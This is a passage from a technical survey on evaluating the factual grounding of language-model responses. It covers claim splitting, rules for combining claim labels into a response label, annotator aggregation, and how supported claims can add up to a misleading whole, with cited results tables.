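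Metropolitansky and Larson designed the method and the tests, and language models did most of the scoring. When the two researchers checked samples by hand, they usually agreed with the models, for instance on 75 of 80 entailment verdicts. They also tested the method with one stage removed at a time. Removing the first stage, which sets aside unverifiable content, lowered the F1 for coverage from 84 to 54. Removing the ambiguity stage lowered it to 76 but hardly changed the result of the context test, so that stage is perhaps less useful for restoring context than its purpose would suggest.

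### What each size of unit loses

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, prefer to check whole sentences, as HAGRID does. They argue that splitting sentences adds errors, and that people read and write in sentences rather than smaller units. Checking whole sentences avoids most of the problems above, but a sentence can contain several claims, and readers can't tell from a single label which of them failed.

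A multi-part sentence can also mislead the checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) observes that when evidence strongly supports two parts of a three-part claim, that support can outweigh a contradiction in the third part, and the checker passes the whole claim. For example, a checker might match "closed in 1978" and "repairs" in the third sentence about the bridge and overlook the year of reopening. In one case from *CREDENCE*, checking the third part separately led to the right verdict. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a splitter together with its checker and still found a recurring error in which the splitter left a multi-part statement whole and the checker passed it on partial evidence.

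Splitting claims into smaller ones has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson take a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags, divide it by state, and then show that someone could keep splitting down to "California exists". Existing methods stop at very different points. Wanner and colleagues applied several to the same set of computer-written biographies and got from 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography, counting only claims that the original sentence supported. The biographies' FActScore also changed with the method used.

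Some statements lose their meaning when divided. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set the precedent that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct and not political disagreements. A splitter could extract that Johnson was impeached and that this set a precedent, but leave out what the precedent was. In the bridge response, "The Harrow Bridge closed in 1978" and "The Harrow Bridge had repairs" would both be supported, but an evaluator who wants to check whether the repairs caused the closure needs a claim that links the two.

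A small claim can also be unclear about whom it describes. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, describe a response about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that says she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A page about a different Ann Jansson can support the bare claim "Ann Jansson won a medal". Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her date of birth and club would identify her more precisely, but then a page that confirms the medal without giving her birth date would no longer support the claim.

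Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose that a claim should identify its subject uniquely and, among the wordings that do so, use the one that the most documents would support. They call such a claim a molecular fact. They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, and counted a verdict as correct only if it agreed with the human label and relied on the right person's page.

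| Type of claim | All claims correct | Unsupported claims correct |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic, with no added context | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a simple instruction to add context | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Adding context helped, but the checker still got most of the unsupported claims wrong. The simple instruction had the best overall accuracy, but it often added more information than necessary. Gunjal and Durrett examined 25 claims per method by hand and judged that 56% of those rewritten with the simple instruction contained too much information, compared with 24% of the molecular ones. These biographies are a deliberately hard case, since most names in most responses are clear without added context.

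In a separate experiment, an estimated 1.7% to 9.6% of rewritten claims contained extra information that could make a supported claim fail. For example, a splitter may rewrite "The album was released in 2018" as "The compilation album was released in 2018." A source that gives the date but doesn't say the album is a compilation would not fully support the rewritten claim.

The effect on the strict label depends on where the extra detail comes from. If the splitter turned the bridge's length into "The Harrow Bridge, which reopened in 1981, is 410 metres long", the claim about length would fail because of the wrong date. This would lower the supported share, but the response would have failed anyway because it contains that date. If the splitter instead added from its own memory that the bridge is in Norfolk, a supported response could fail because of a detail it doesn't contain. Metropolitansky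 and Larson criticize the molecular method on similar grounds, because it uses the language model's existing knowledge to tell people apart.

### Whether splitting makes checking more accurate

The evidence is mixed on whether checkers do better on simple claims than on complicated ones. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small model for checking statements against documents, split each statement into two to four facts and counted it as supported only if every fact was. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, some specialized checkers improved, and others got worse. Because splitting required two to four times as many checks, *MiniCheck* advised against doing so without a clear benefit.

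In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) looked for the reason. They combined three splitting methods with three checkers and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. AlignScore is an older specialized checker and the weakest of the three.

| Text and checker | Unsplit | Split by VeriScore | Split by FActScore |
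|---|---|---|---|
| Single statements, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Single statements, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| Whole responses, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| Whole responses, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Splitting tended to help when the checker was weak or the text was long, and to hurt when a good checker faced a short statement. Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, with k₀ the complexity of the original text and k₁ that of the smaller claims. Let e be the chance of an error in finding evidence for the unsplit text, and E the combined chance of errors from splitting and from the additional searches. The gain from splitting is then

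gain = A(k₁) × (1 − E) − A(k₀) × (1 − e).

With invented values of E = 0.15 and e = 0.05, a weak checker that is right 70% of the time on the whole text and 90% on single claims gains from splitting, since 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 is more than 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. A strong checker whose accuracy rises from 92% on the whole text to 95% on single claims loses, since 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.808 is less than 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874. The strong checker could already handle the whole text, so splitting mostly adds noise. Hu and colleagues did not measure E or e separately, so the formula is an untested explanation that fits their results.

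Their best evidence for it comes from texts they built by joining one to nine annotated sentences. For a single sentence, F1 was highest without splitting, at 0.94, and fell to 0.85 when they forced the splitter to produce nine claims. For nine sentences, F1 was highest with six claims, at 0.73, compared with 0.62 both without splitting and with nine claims.

These checkers are now old, and the pattern suggests that splitting should help today's stronger checkers less. Later work fits this fairly well. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered accuracy on numerical claims when the checker already used extra computation to reason through several attempts. Those attempts already covered different aspects of a claim, and some of the sub-questions led the model toward irrelevant points. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a small model to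 decide whether to split each claim further.

The benefit of splitting also depends on the evidence supplied for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on a test set that supplied matching evidence for each part of a claim. The gain almost vanished when every part received the same evidence as the full claim. On another test set, splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07.

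Splitting a response into claims is useful mainly because it shows where the errors are and lets an evaluator calculate the share of claims that are supported. Accuracy alone is a weak reason to split, even when the evaluator checks the response against one short source. Not having to search removes much of the noise, which should make splitting safer for attribution than for fact-checking on the open web, but *MiniCheck* also used fixed documents and found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting.

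### Why splitting errors matter more under the strict rule

If the splitter omits "The Harrow Bridge reopened in 1981", the response wrongly passes because the other five claims are supported. Now suppose the response gives the correct year, 1980. If the splitter misparses the first sentence and adds "Ada Lindqvist opened the Harrow Bridge in 1932", the response wrongly fails because the source doesn't support that claim. It can also fail if the splitter returns "It reopened in 1980" and the checker marks the claim unsupported because the claim doesn't identify "it".

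| Splitting error | Strict label | Supported share, 6 claims | Supported share, 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the only unsupported claim | fail becomes pass | 83% becomes 100% | 97.5% becomes 100% |
| Invents an unsupported claim | pass becomes fail | 100% becomes 86% | 100% becomes 97.6% |
| Strips a supported claim of its subject, so it fails | pass becomes fail | 100% becomes 83% | 100% becomes 97.5% |

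The supported share changes less in a longer response, because each claim is a smaller part of the total, but the strict label switches between pass and fail regardless of length. A claim stripped of its context can also cause the opposite error. If the source includes pages about several bridges, "It reopened in 1981" might match the wrong bridge and be marked as supported.

The strict label is more fragile in some respects but not all. Duplicate claims don't affect it, and neither does splitting the response more finely, as long as all the content is kept. Omitting a supported claim also leaves the label unchanged if the splitter gets the rest right. A response with ten unsupported claims could pass only if the splitter lost all ten. Splitting errors are most likely to change the label when a response has one unsupported claim or none, and good models produce many such responses.

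Claimify's coverage figures give a rough estimate of how often an unsupported claim would go unnoticed because the splitter missed it. If a response has exactly one unsupported element, and the splitter misses unsupported elements as often as supported ones, the response would wrongly pass about 12% of the time with Claimify and 44% with VeriScore, even with a perfect checker.

Splitting a response can also introduce claims that the response didn't make. Wanner and colleagues' own method produced an average of 43.5 claims per biography, of which 1.2, or less than 3%, were not supported by the sentence they came from. These claims tended to lack support in the outside source too, so they could fail many sound biographies under the rule that every claim must be supported. The model that judged the claims may have wrongly marked some of them as unsupported.

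Newer splitters are better. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a 2026 comparative study, two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. They found one claim that misstated the response, 13 that needed outside context, and three omissions. The study reasonably calls this highly reliable, since 99.8% of the claims were faithful. The 17 faults average more than one per response, but far fewer than 15 strict labels would be wrong, because most of the faults were missing context, which a checker can often work around, and several may have fallen in the same response. Even so, a fault rate that would barely change an average can be high enough to matter for the strict score.

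*VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, measured how errors in splitting affect an average score. Its researchers found problems in 11 of 120 passages that had been split into claims. When they corrected the 11 by hand and ran the checker again, scores changed by only 0.006 on average across all 120. The problems were mostly minor, but the same test with strict labels could have shown a larger effect.

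Wanner and colleagues recommend a filter that compares each claim with the sentence it came from and deletes it if the sentence does not support it. This removes most invented claims and takes little extra work, but it can't find omissions because it checks only the claims already on the list. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o review the list for omissions and other faults, then revise it. On whole responses with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% for FActScore's claims, but only from 67.3% to 68.3% for VeriScore's. Wan and colleagues think that such reviews are no longer worthwhile with current models and can themselves cause over-splitting. That may be right for an average score, but a review is easier to justify when one omission can decide the label.

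A safeguard that takes less work is to check whole sentences as well as claims. If the splitter drops the 1981 reopening, every remaining claim passes but the third sentence should still fail, so the evaluator knows where to look. The sentence check will miss some errors, for the reason *CREDENCE* gives, but it does not depend on the splitter finding every claim.

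## Combining claim labels into a label for the response

After a checker has labelled each claim, the evaluator must decide how to combine the labels into one for the response. The strict rule takes the lowest label. Other rules take an average, allow some errors, or give credit for how much the response covers. In the table, S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ is the number of supported claims out of n. For the Harrow Bridge response, S = 5 and n = 6.

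| Rule | Formula | Harrow Bridge response |
|---|---|---|
| All claims supported (strict rule) | min(s₁, …, sₙ) | fail |
| Supported share | S / n | 5/6 = 83% |
| Share above a threshold t | pass if S / n ≥ t | pass at 80%, fail at 90% |
| No major error | pass if every unsupported claim is a minor error | pass if a reopening date one year out is minor |
| Share weighted by importance wᵢ | (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) | 5/8 = 63% if the reopening date counts three times |
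| F1@K, with a target of K supported claims | 2PR / (P + R), where P = S / n and R is the smaller of S / K and 1 | 91% for K = 5, 63% for K = 10 |

The same six labels can produce a pass, a fail or a score anywhere from 63% to 91%.

### Shares and thresholds

The supported share is a common choice for long answers. *FactScore* (2023), which introduced the method for scoring biographies, argues that a yes-or-no judgment is inadequate for long texts because they often mix supported and unsupported information. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) also moved away from the strict rule in *RARR*, a system that searches for evidence about a model's text and edits the text to agree with that evidence. To measure attribution, they had annotators apply the AIS test to each sentence and reported the average instead of a single verdict on the passage.

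In the automatic version, a model estimates the probability that a snippet of evidence entails a sentence. A sentence's score is the highest probability from any one snippet, and the passage's score is the average over its sentences. A passage with two sentences that score 0.9 and 0.3 therefore scores 0.6, which is no longer a count of supported sentences.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) also average over sentences in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their test set, ALCE, has questions that a model must answer with citations, and a sentence scores 1 if the passages it cites, joined together, entail it. They score every sentence because they observed that nearly all sentences in model outputs need a citation. If the first three sentences of the bridge response cited the source, the response would score 50%, because the third sentence and "It is well worth a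 visit" would both score 0.

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) leaves out sentences that the retrieved passages could not be expected to support, such as a restatement of the user's question or a conclusion from earlier sentences. Annotators put about 13% of the statements they examined into these categories. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier measure that gives such statements the highest rating, because this inflates the scores of long responses that contain many of them. In the bridge response, counting the opinion as a seventh, supported claim would raise the share of supported claims from 83% to 86%.

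The choice of statements to average can also change which model ranks first. When Xu and colleagues counted missing citations against a model, Llama-3-70b scored 0.909 and GPT-4o scored 0.898. When they averaged only over statements that had citations, GPT-4o led by 0.949 to 0.926. GPT-4o left more statements uncited, which the second average does not count.

A threshold turns the share back into a pass or a fail, and a threshold of 100% is the strict rule. A lower threshold allows some errors, but the label then depends on how the splitter divides the text. With a threshold of 82%, the bridge response passes if the list has six claims. It fails if the splitter keeps "closed in 1978 for repairs" as one claim, because the share falls to 80%. It is also hard to justify 82% over 75% or 90%. A threshold may still help decide which responses a person should review first.

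### Counting only serious errors

Under the "no major error" rule, a response fails if any claim has mᵢ = 1 and sᵢ = 0, where mᵢ is 1 if an error in claim i would be major and 0 if it would be minor. OpenAI uses this rule when it reports the percentage of responses with at least one major error. The bridge response would probably pass for a tourist and fail for someone writing a history of the bridge.

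Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, use a scale of severity instead of two classes. They had annotators mark unsupported spans in 750 summaries, 75 from each of ten models, and give each span one of three labels:

- Benign: the article does not contain the information, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- Questionable: people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
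- Unwanted: the article contradicts it, or it is neither supported by the article nor true.

A summary takes the label of its worst span. If the labels are numbered 0 for no hallucination, 1 for benign, 2 for questionable and 3 for unwanted, the summary's label is the maximum over its spans. Under the strict rule, a summary passes only if its label is 0, while under a rule that rejects only unwanted content, it passes with any label below 3.

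| Share of summaries that fail (rank among ten models) | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% (5) | 66.7% (6) | 77.3% (5) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from third place to seventh because 16 of its 75 summaries contained benign additions but no worse errors. These models are old, and Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary summaries. In the first column, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo differ by only three summaries out of 75.

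A benign addition is true but missing from the article, while a minor error, such as a misspelled name, is false but does little harm. An evaluator who excuses minor errors still checks for support, but more leniently. Excusing benign additions partly replaces support with truth as the standard, so an evaluator who wants to measure attribution should count those additions as failures.

Some test sets include labels at more than one level. *RAGTruth* (2024) labels nearly 18,000 responses, both as a whole and word by word, and grades the intensity of each hallucination. An evaluator could use these labels to apply either the strict rule or a rule that counts only severe errors. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a detector on RAGTruth but scores it only on whole answers.

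*FELM* (Chen, 2023) labels segments of responses. *OpenFactCheck* (2024) converts part of FELM and two other test sets to a format that stores a label for each claim and another for the response. In the sample record, a user asks who the CEO of Twitter is, and the response names Jack Dorsey and adds several facts about him. The claim that Dorsey is the CEO and the response as a whole are both labeled "false". The strict rule would give the response this label, but so would the "no major error" rule, because the false claim is the answer to the question.

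### Weighting claims by importance

With a weighted share, errors in important claims lower the score more. If a user asks when the Harrow Bridge reopened, an evaluator might give the reopening date a weight of 3 and every other claim a weight of 1. The response then scores 5/8, or 63%. If the user asks how long the bridge is and the length gets the weight of 3, the same response scores 7/8, or 88%. The weights therefore depend on the question as well as the response.

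*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tests how much an unweighted share misses. Its dataset, VitalErrors, uses 6,733 questions from six existing sets. Of these, 3,000 have a single answer, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then wrote two altered versions, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that falsified it, with as few other changes as possible.

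For example, one question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The normal response gives the answer as Apache, the second version omits the sentence with the answer, and the third replaces "Apache tribe" with "Sioux tribe".

GPT-4o also split the responses into claims, checked them, and labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question. To measure omissions, it made a separate list of facts from the source documents and checked which ones each response covered. The table shows the results for questions with a single answer.

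| Measure | Normal | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported share of all claims (FActScore) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Supported share of vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Responses with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital facts covered | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Falsifying the answer lowered FActScore by only 6 points. This is roughly the expected drop, because responses averaged about 22 claims and one extra false claim in 22 lowers the score by about 4.5 points. For open-ended questions, which had about 29 claims per response, FActScore fell from 83.6% to 78.8%. The score is an accurate average, but it does not show whether the one claim the reader asked for is right.

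None of the first three measures detects a missing answer, because they check only the claims that the response makes. Every rule that does this, including the strict rule, has the same weakness. Responses without their key fact even did slightly better than normal ones on two of the three measures. Only the coverage measure fell sharply, from 52.4% to 27.5%.

The strict rule separated normal from falsified responses best when applied only to vital claims, failing 45.0% of the normal responses and 89.5% of the falsified ones. Applying it to all claims would probably have separated them much less well, because the normal responses averaged about four unsupported claims each and most would have failed. This is a good reason to limit the strict rule to vital claims in long responses. However, nearly half of the normal responses failed even this narrower version, so a failing label is only weak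 evidence that the main answer is wrong.

The method worked less well for open-ended questions, where the corresponding failure rates were 52.7% and 73.8%. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in these responses as vital, so there were many more chances for one to be wrong. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace.

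The results may also overstate how well the method works, because the same model chose which fact to falsify and later decided which claims were vital. Its two judgments of importance probably agree more closely than the judgments of two different models, or of a model and a reader, would. Some falsified responses also contradict themselves. For example, the altered Geronimo response still mentions the Chiricahua Apache later in the sentence, so a reader might notice the error.

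Labels such as "vital" avoid the need for exact weights. Wanner and colleagues also tried weights that decline steadily with a claim's rank, but kept them out of their main measures because using them assumes that every claim is strictly more important than the next. If the six bridge claims had weights from 6 down to 1, the response would score 71% with the reopening date ranked first and 95% with it ranked last. Wanner and colleagues say it is unclear where the weights should come from, and suggest that they would have to reflect users' preferences.

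### Giving credit for coverage

A response that makes only one claim has a supported share of 100% if that claim is supported, so some evaluators combine the share with a measure of how much the response says. SAFE was published with LongFact, a set of questions that ask for long answers, and a score called F1@K. The evaluator chooses K, the number of supported claims that a response needs for full recall. Precision is the supported share, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 0 if no claim is supported. VeriScore uses the same kind of recall.

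As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (n + K).

The same bridge response scores 10/11 (91%) for K = 5, 10/16 (63%) for K = 10, and 10/26 (38%) for K = 20. The scores differ only because the evaluator's view of how long a good answer should be has changed.

F1@K also changes when adding a claim raises the score. If a new claim has probability p of being supported and the response hasn't yet reached its target, the expected score after adding it is 2(S + p) / (n + 1 + K). This is higher than the current score if p is greater than S / (n + K), which is half the current score. For the bridge response with K = 10, a new claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above 31%. The chance must be above 83% to raise the expected supported share, and adding a claim never raises the strict label. A model can therefore improve its expected F1@K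 with guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. This may be acceptable for brainstorming, but it is a poor incentive if readers rely on each claim.

The target also counts claims regardless of whether they are useful. Ten supported claims about Ada Lindqvist's childhood would count as much towards K as ten about the bridge. *VeriFact* (2025) instead calculates recall as the share of a list of reference facts that the response covers, and combines it with precision in an F1 score. This measures relevance better, but someone has to prepare a list for every question. ALCE (Gao et al.) also uses a list, but caps the number of items a response needs. For questions that ask for a list, such as the films an actor appeared in, it gives full recall to a response with at least five correct items, because users often want only a few examples.

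Gao and colleagues faced a related problem with RARR, because an editor could achieve perfect attribution by replacing the whole text with a retrieved document. They therefore also measured how much of the original text and its intent survived the editing. They reported both scores and their harmonic mean, which is better than reporting only the combined figure, because an F1 score of 63% could come from a short response with one error or a long one full of errors.

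### Averaging over many responses

Suppose response A makes two claims, one of them unsupported, and response B makes 18 claims, all supported. There are three reasonable ways to summarise the errors:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled claim error rate | 1 error / 20 claims | 5% |
| Average claim error rate per response | (1/2 + 0/18) / 2 | 25% |
| Responses that fail the strict rule | 1 of 2 | 50% |

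If the unsupported claim were in response B instead, the pooled rate would still be 5% and half the responses would still fail. The average rate per response would fall from 25% to 2.8%, because the error would be one of 18 claims instead of one of two.

The pooled rate gives every claim the same weight, so response B accounts for 90% of the result. Averaging per response weights the responses equally instead, so each claim in A counts nine times as much as a claim in B. An editor who has to correct the whole batch would want the pooled rate, because it shows how many corrections to expect. The average per response is more useful to someone who wants to know how reliable a typical answer is. If a report gives only "the claim error rate", readers can't tell which one it means, and here the two differ by a factor of five.

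Readers can also mistake an average share of supported sentences for a share of fully supported responses. For ALCE, Gao and colleagues reported that, on one set of questions, even the best models lacked complete citation support 50% of the time. This figure is based on a score that takes the share of supported sentences in each response and averages it over the responses. ChatGPT scored 51.1% in the basic setup. A response's strict label can never be higher than its supported share, so at most 51.1% of ChatGPT's answers could have been fully supported. The strict score would be that high only if every answer was either entirely supported or entirely unsupported, so it was probably much lower.

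This limit does not apply when claims are pooled across responses. If nine responses each make one supported claim and the tenth makes 100 unsupported claims, the strict score is 90%, but only 9 of the 109 claims, or about 8%, are supported.

The same choice arises when an evaluator combines several test sets. Cheng and colleagues calculate the headline FACTS Score as the average accuracy on four tests, so the strict grounding score contributes one quarter however many requests its test contains. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by the total number of hallucinated or invalid responses across four sets, so larger sets have more influence on the ranking. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that readers learn most from the separate scores.

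### Combining several annotators

When several annotators label the same response, the result can depend on whether the evaluator first combines the different annotators' labels for each sentence or each annotator's labels for all the sentences. Suppose three annotators check a response with three sentences, and each rejects a different one. If the evaluator first takes a majority vote on each sentence, every sentence passes two to one, so the response is labeled as supported. If the evaluator first applies the rule that every claim must be supported to each annotator's labels, all three annotators reject the response, so a majority vote labels it as unsupported.

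| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Whole response under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | unsupported | supported | supported | fail |
| Annotator 2 | supported | unsupported | supported | fail |
| Annotator 3 | supported | supported | unsupported | fail |
| Majority | supported | supported | supported | fail |

If the evaluator takes a majority vote on each sentence and then applies the strict rule, the response passes, because each sentence is supported by two votes to one. If the evaluator first applies the strict rule to each annotator's labels, the response fails for all three annotators. The bottom row is inconsistent because the majority accepts every sentence but rejects the response.

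A better voting rule cannot remove this problem entirely. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure for combining people's judgments on logically connected statements can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every consistent set of individual judgments.
- It gives each person the same influence.
- It decides every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement.
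- Its collective judgments are always complete and consistent with one another.

The connected statements here are "sentence 1 is supported", "sentence 2 is supported", "sentence 3 is supported" and "the whole response is supported". Evaluators usually give up the third condition. They take votes on either the sentences or the whole response, and don't let votes on the other override the result.

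Voting on sentences is always at least as lenient as voting on whole responses. If a majority rejects some sentence, everyone in that majority must also fail the response, so the response fails under both methods. The reverse is not true, as the example shows. An even stricter method fails the response if any annotator rejects any sentence.

The best choice depends on why the annotators disagree. If the three rejections are careless mistakes, voting on each sentence correctly discards them. If each annotator found a real error that the other two overlooked, the response has three errors and should fail. Bao and colleagues found that even experienced annotators miss hallucinations. Agreement was as low as zero in some of their first rounds and rose considerably after the annotators discussed their disagreements. This suggests that an evaluator should recheck a sentence that only one annotator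 rejected before outvoting that annotator.

FaithBench uses the strictest method, giving each summary the most severe label that any annotator gave to any span. At least two annotators checked every summary, and a third checked most of them. When Tamber and colleagues reused the summaries, they took the most severe label that a majority of annotators gave.

| Summary label | Most severe from any annotator | Most severe from a majority |
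|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 424 | 396 |
| Questionable | 77 | 67 |
| Benign | 74 | 84 |
| Consistent | 175 | 203 |

The number of summaries without a hallucination rose by 28, or 16%, although the summaries had not changed. Tamber and colleagues also dropped the benign and questionable summaries when they tested detectors, because those labels were more ambiguous. Bao and colleagues had kept them, counting benign summaries as acceptable and questionable ones as hallucinated.

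These changes made little difference to some detectors. Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 52.0% under the original labels and 52.6% under the new ones. This is weak evidence that the labels don't matter, because a detector close to chance (50%) would do about equally badly under almost any labels. GPT-4o rose from 56.2% to 62.5% with similar instructions, and leaving out the borderline cases may explain part of the gain.

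When every annotator labels the same sentences, averaging gives the same result whether the evaluator averages over sentences or annotators first. In the example with three annotators, each would find two thirds of the sentences supported, and averaging the annotators' labels for each sentence first also gives two thirds. But taking a majority vote on each sentence before calculating the share would raise it to 100%. For CiteEval, Xu and colleagues average three annotators' ratings for each statement and then average over the statements. They use a majority vote only to decide which statements need a citation.

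## When supported sentences add up to an unsupported response

Readers learn from a response's prose which statements are about the same person, what happened first and what caused what. A splitter can lose all of this when it turns the prose into a list of claims, so a response can mislead readers even if every claim on the list is supported. The rules for combining claim labels don't account for this, because they are all based on the assumption that a response means no more than its claims do one at a time.

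### Two people in one biography

An early Llama model wrote in a biography of Dick Hanley that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each date matches one of the pages, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% and passes the strict rule that every claim must be supported, although the two dates belong to different men.

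In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) measured how often this happens. They randomly chose 500 names from Wikipedia pages that list people who share a name. For each name, they retrieved five short Wikipedia passages, which could be about different people, and told language models to write a biography with citations, using only those passages.

D-FActScore is a modified version of FActScore. To score a biography, the evaluator first groups the claims that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the whole group against that person's page only. The score is still the share of supported claims. A biography of John Hemming that combined facts about three men had a FActScore of 100% and a D-FActScore of 71%.

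Three annotators labelled 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied more sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at telling different people apart. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order but found a gap of 8.9 points between Llama's two scores, compared with the annotators' 16.4.

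These models are from 2023, and Chiang and Lee chose the names to cause confusion, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use today. The problem persists, however. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), which collects facts from language models, had people check entries that its method had merged. One merged pair referred to two different women named Eleonora Gonzaga, who lived a century apart.

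Citations don't prevent a response from mixing up people who share a name, because each sentence can cite a page that supports it. Decontextualisation, which rewrites each claim so that it can be understood alone, can help if the splitter includes the response's own description of the person, as in "the footballer Ann Jansson". With that description added, the claim "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" would be labelled unsupported.

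### Order, cause and omission

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers notice when a text presents events in the wrong order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a text says she went out with John before the violence, the same events suggest that she provoked it.

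The researchers started with 1,303 correct summaries of television episodes and books. A language model split each summary into events, a separate algorithm shuffled them, and the model then wrote a new text in which each event seemed to follow from the one before. They measured how well checkers separated the correct texts from the altered ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. FActScore reached 50.5%. The same language model reached 64.2% when it judged each text as a whole.

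The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and current models would probably judge whole texts better. A better model would not help FActScore much, however, because shuffling the events leaves the list of facts almost unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues' own measure, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and adds a score for order:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D.

Here α is the fraction of facts that are events, E and D are the fractions of events and descriptions that are supported, and O is 1 minus the fraction of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a response has four events and two descriptions, all supported, but one of the six event pairs is reversed. Its score is 4/6 × 1 × 5/6 + 2/6 × 1 = 0.89. The penalty is small even if the reversed pair swaps a cause and its effect. DoveScore reached only 65.3% overall, and 57.9% on texts with the fewest reversed pairs.

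An evaluator who uses the strict rule could also count the order of events as additional claims, such as "the violence came before the outing". A single sequence of n events adds only n − 1 of these claims, one for each pair of consecutive events.

Causes are harder to check because a response may only imply them. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but "because" states a false link between them, which a careful splitter can extract and a checker can reject. But if the bridge response had said "Ada Lindqvist designed the Harrow Bridge. It had to close for repairs," some readers would conclude that the design was bad, even though the response doesn't state this.

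A response can also mislead by leaving something out. "The Harrow Bridge closed in 1978 for repairs" is supported, but a reader planning a trip may think the bridge is still closed. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of stating that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a census without mentioning that the government will provide them. In an example from *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a news report presents a mayor's speech as the cause of street protests and leaves out budget cuts and a strike. Checking each claim in a response doesn't catch an omission, because an omission adds no claim to check.

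### Why the AIS annotators judged whole summaries

Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries of news articles, instead of sentences or spans as in some earlier studies, because two pieces of text may each be attributable to an article but convey something different from it when combined. Their examples are events placed in the wrong order and pronouns that refer to the wrong person after sentences have moved. They also told annotators to reject an output that misrepresents the source through misleading wording or missing context.

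Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, provide the best evidence that supported sentences can add up to an unsupported response. They examined 1,600 news summaries produced by 16 systems that copy sentences or parts of sentences without rewriting them. Nearly every copied piece would pass a check by itself, but 30.3% of the summaries had at least one of five types of fault.

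| Fault | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or phrase refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A pronoun or phrase has no clear reference | 15.4% |
| A false connection between passages | 1.1% |
| A connection with one side missing | 10.7% |
| Misleading in some other way | 4.9% |

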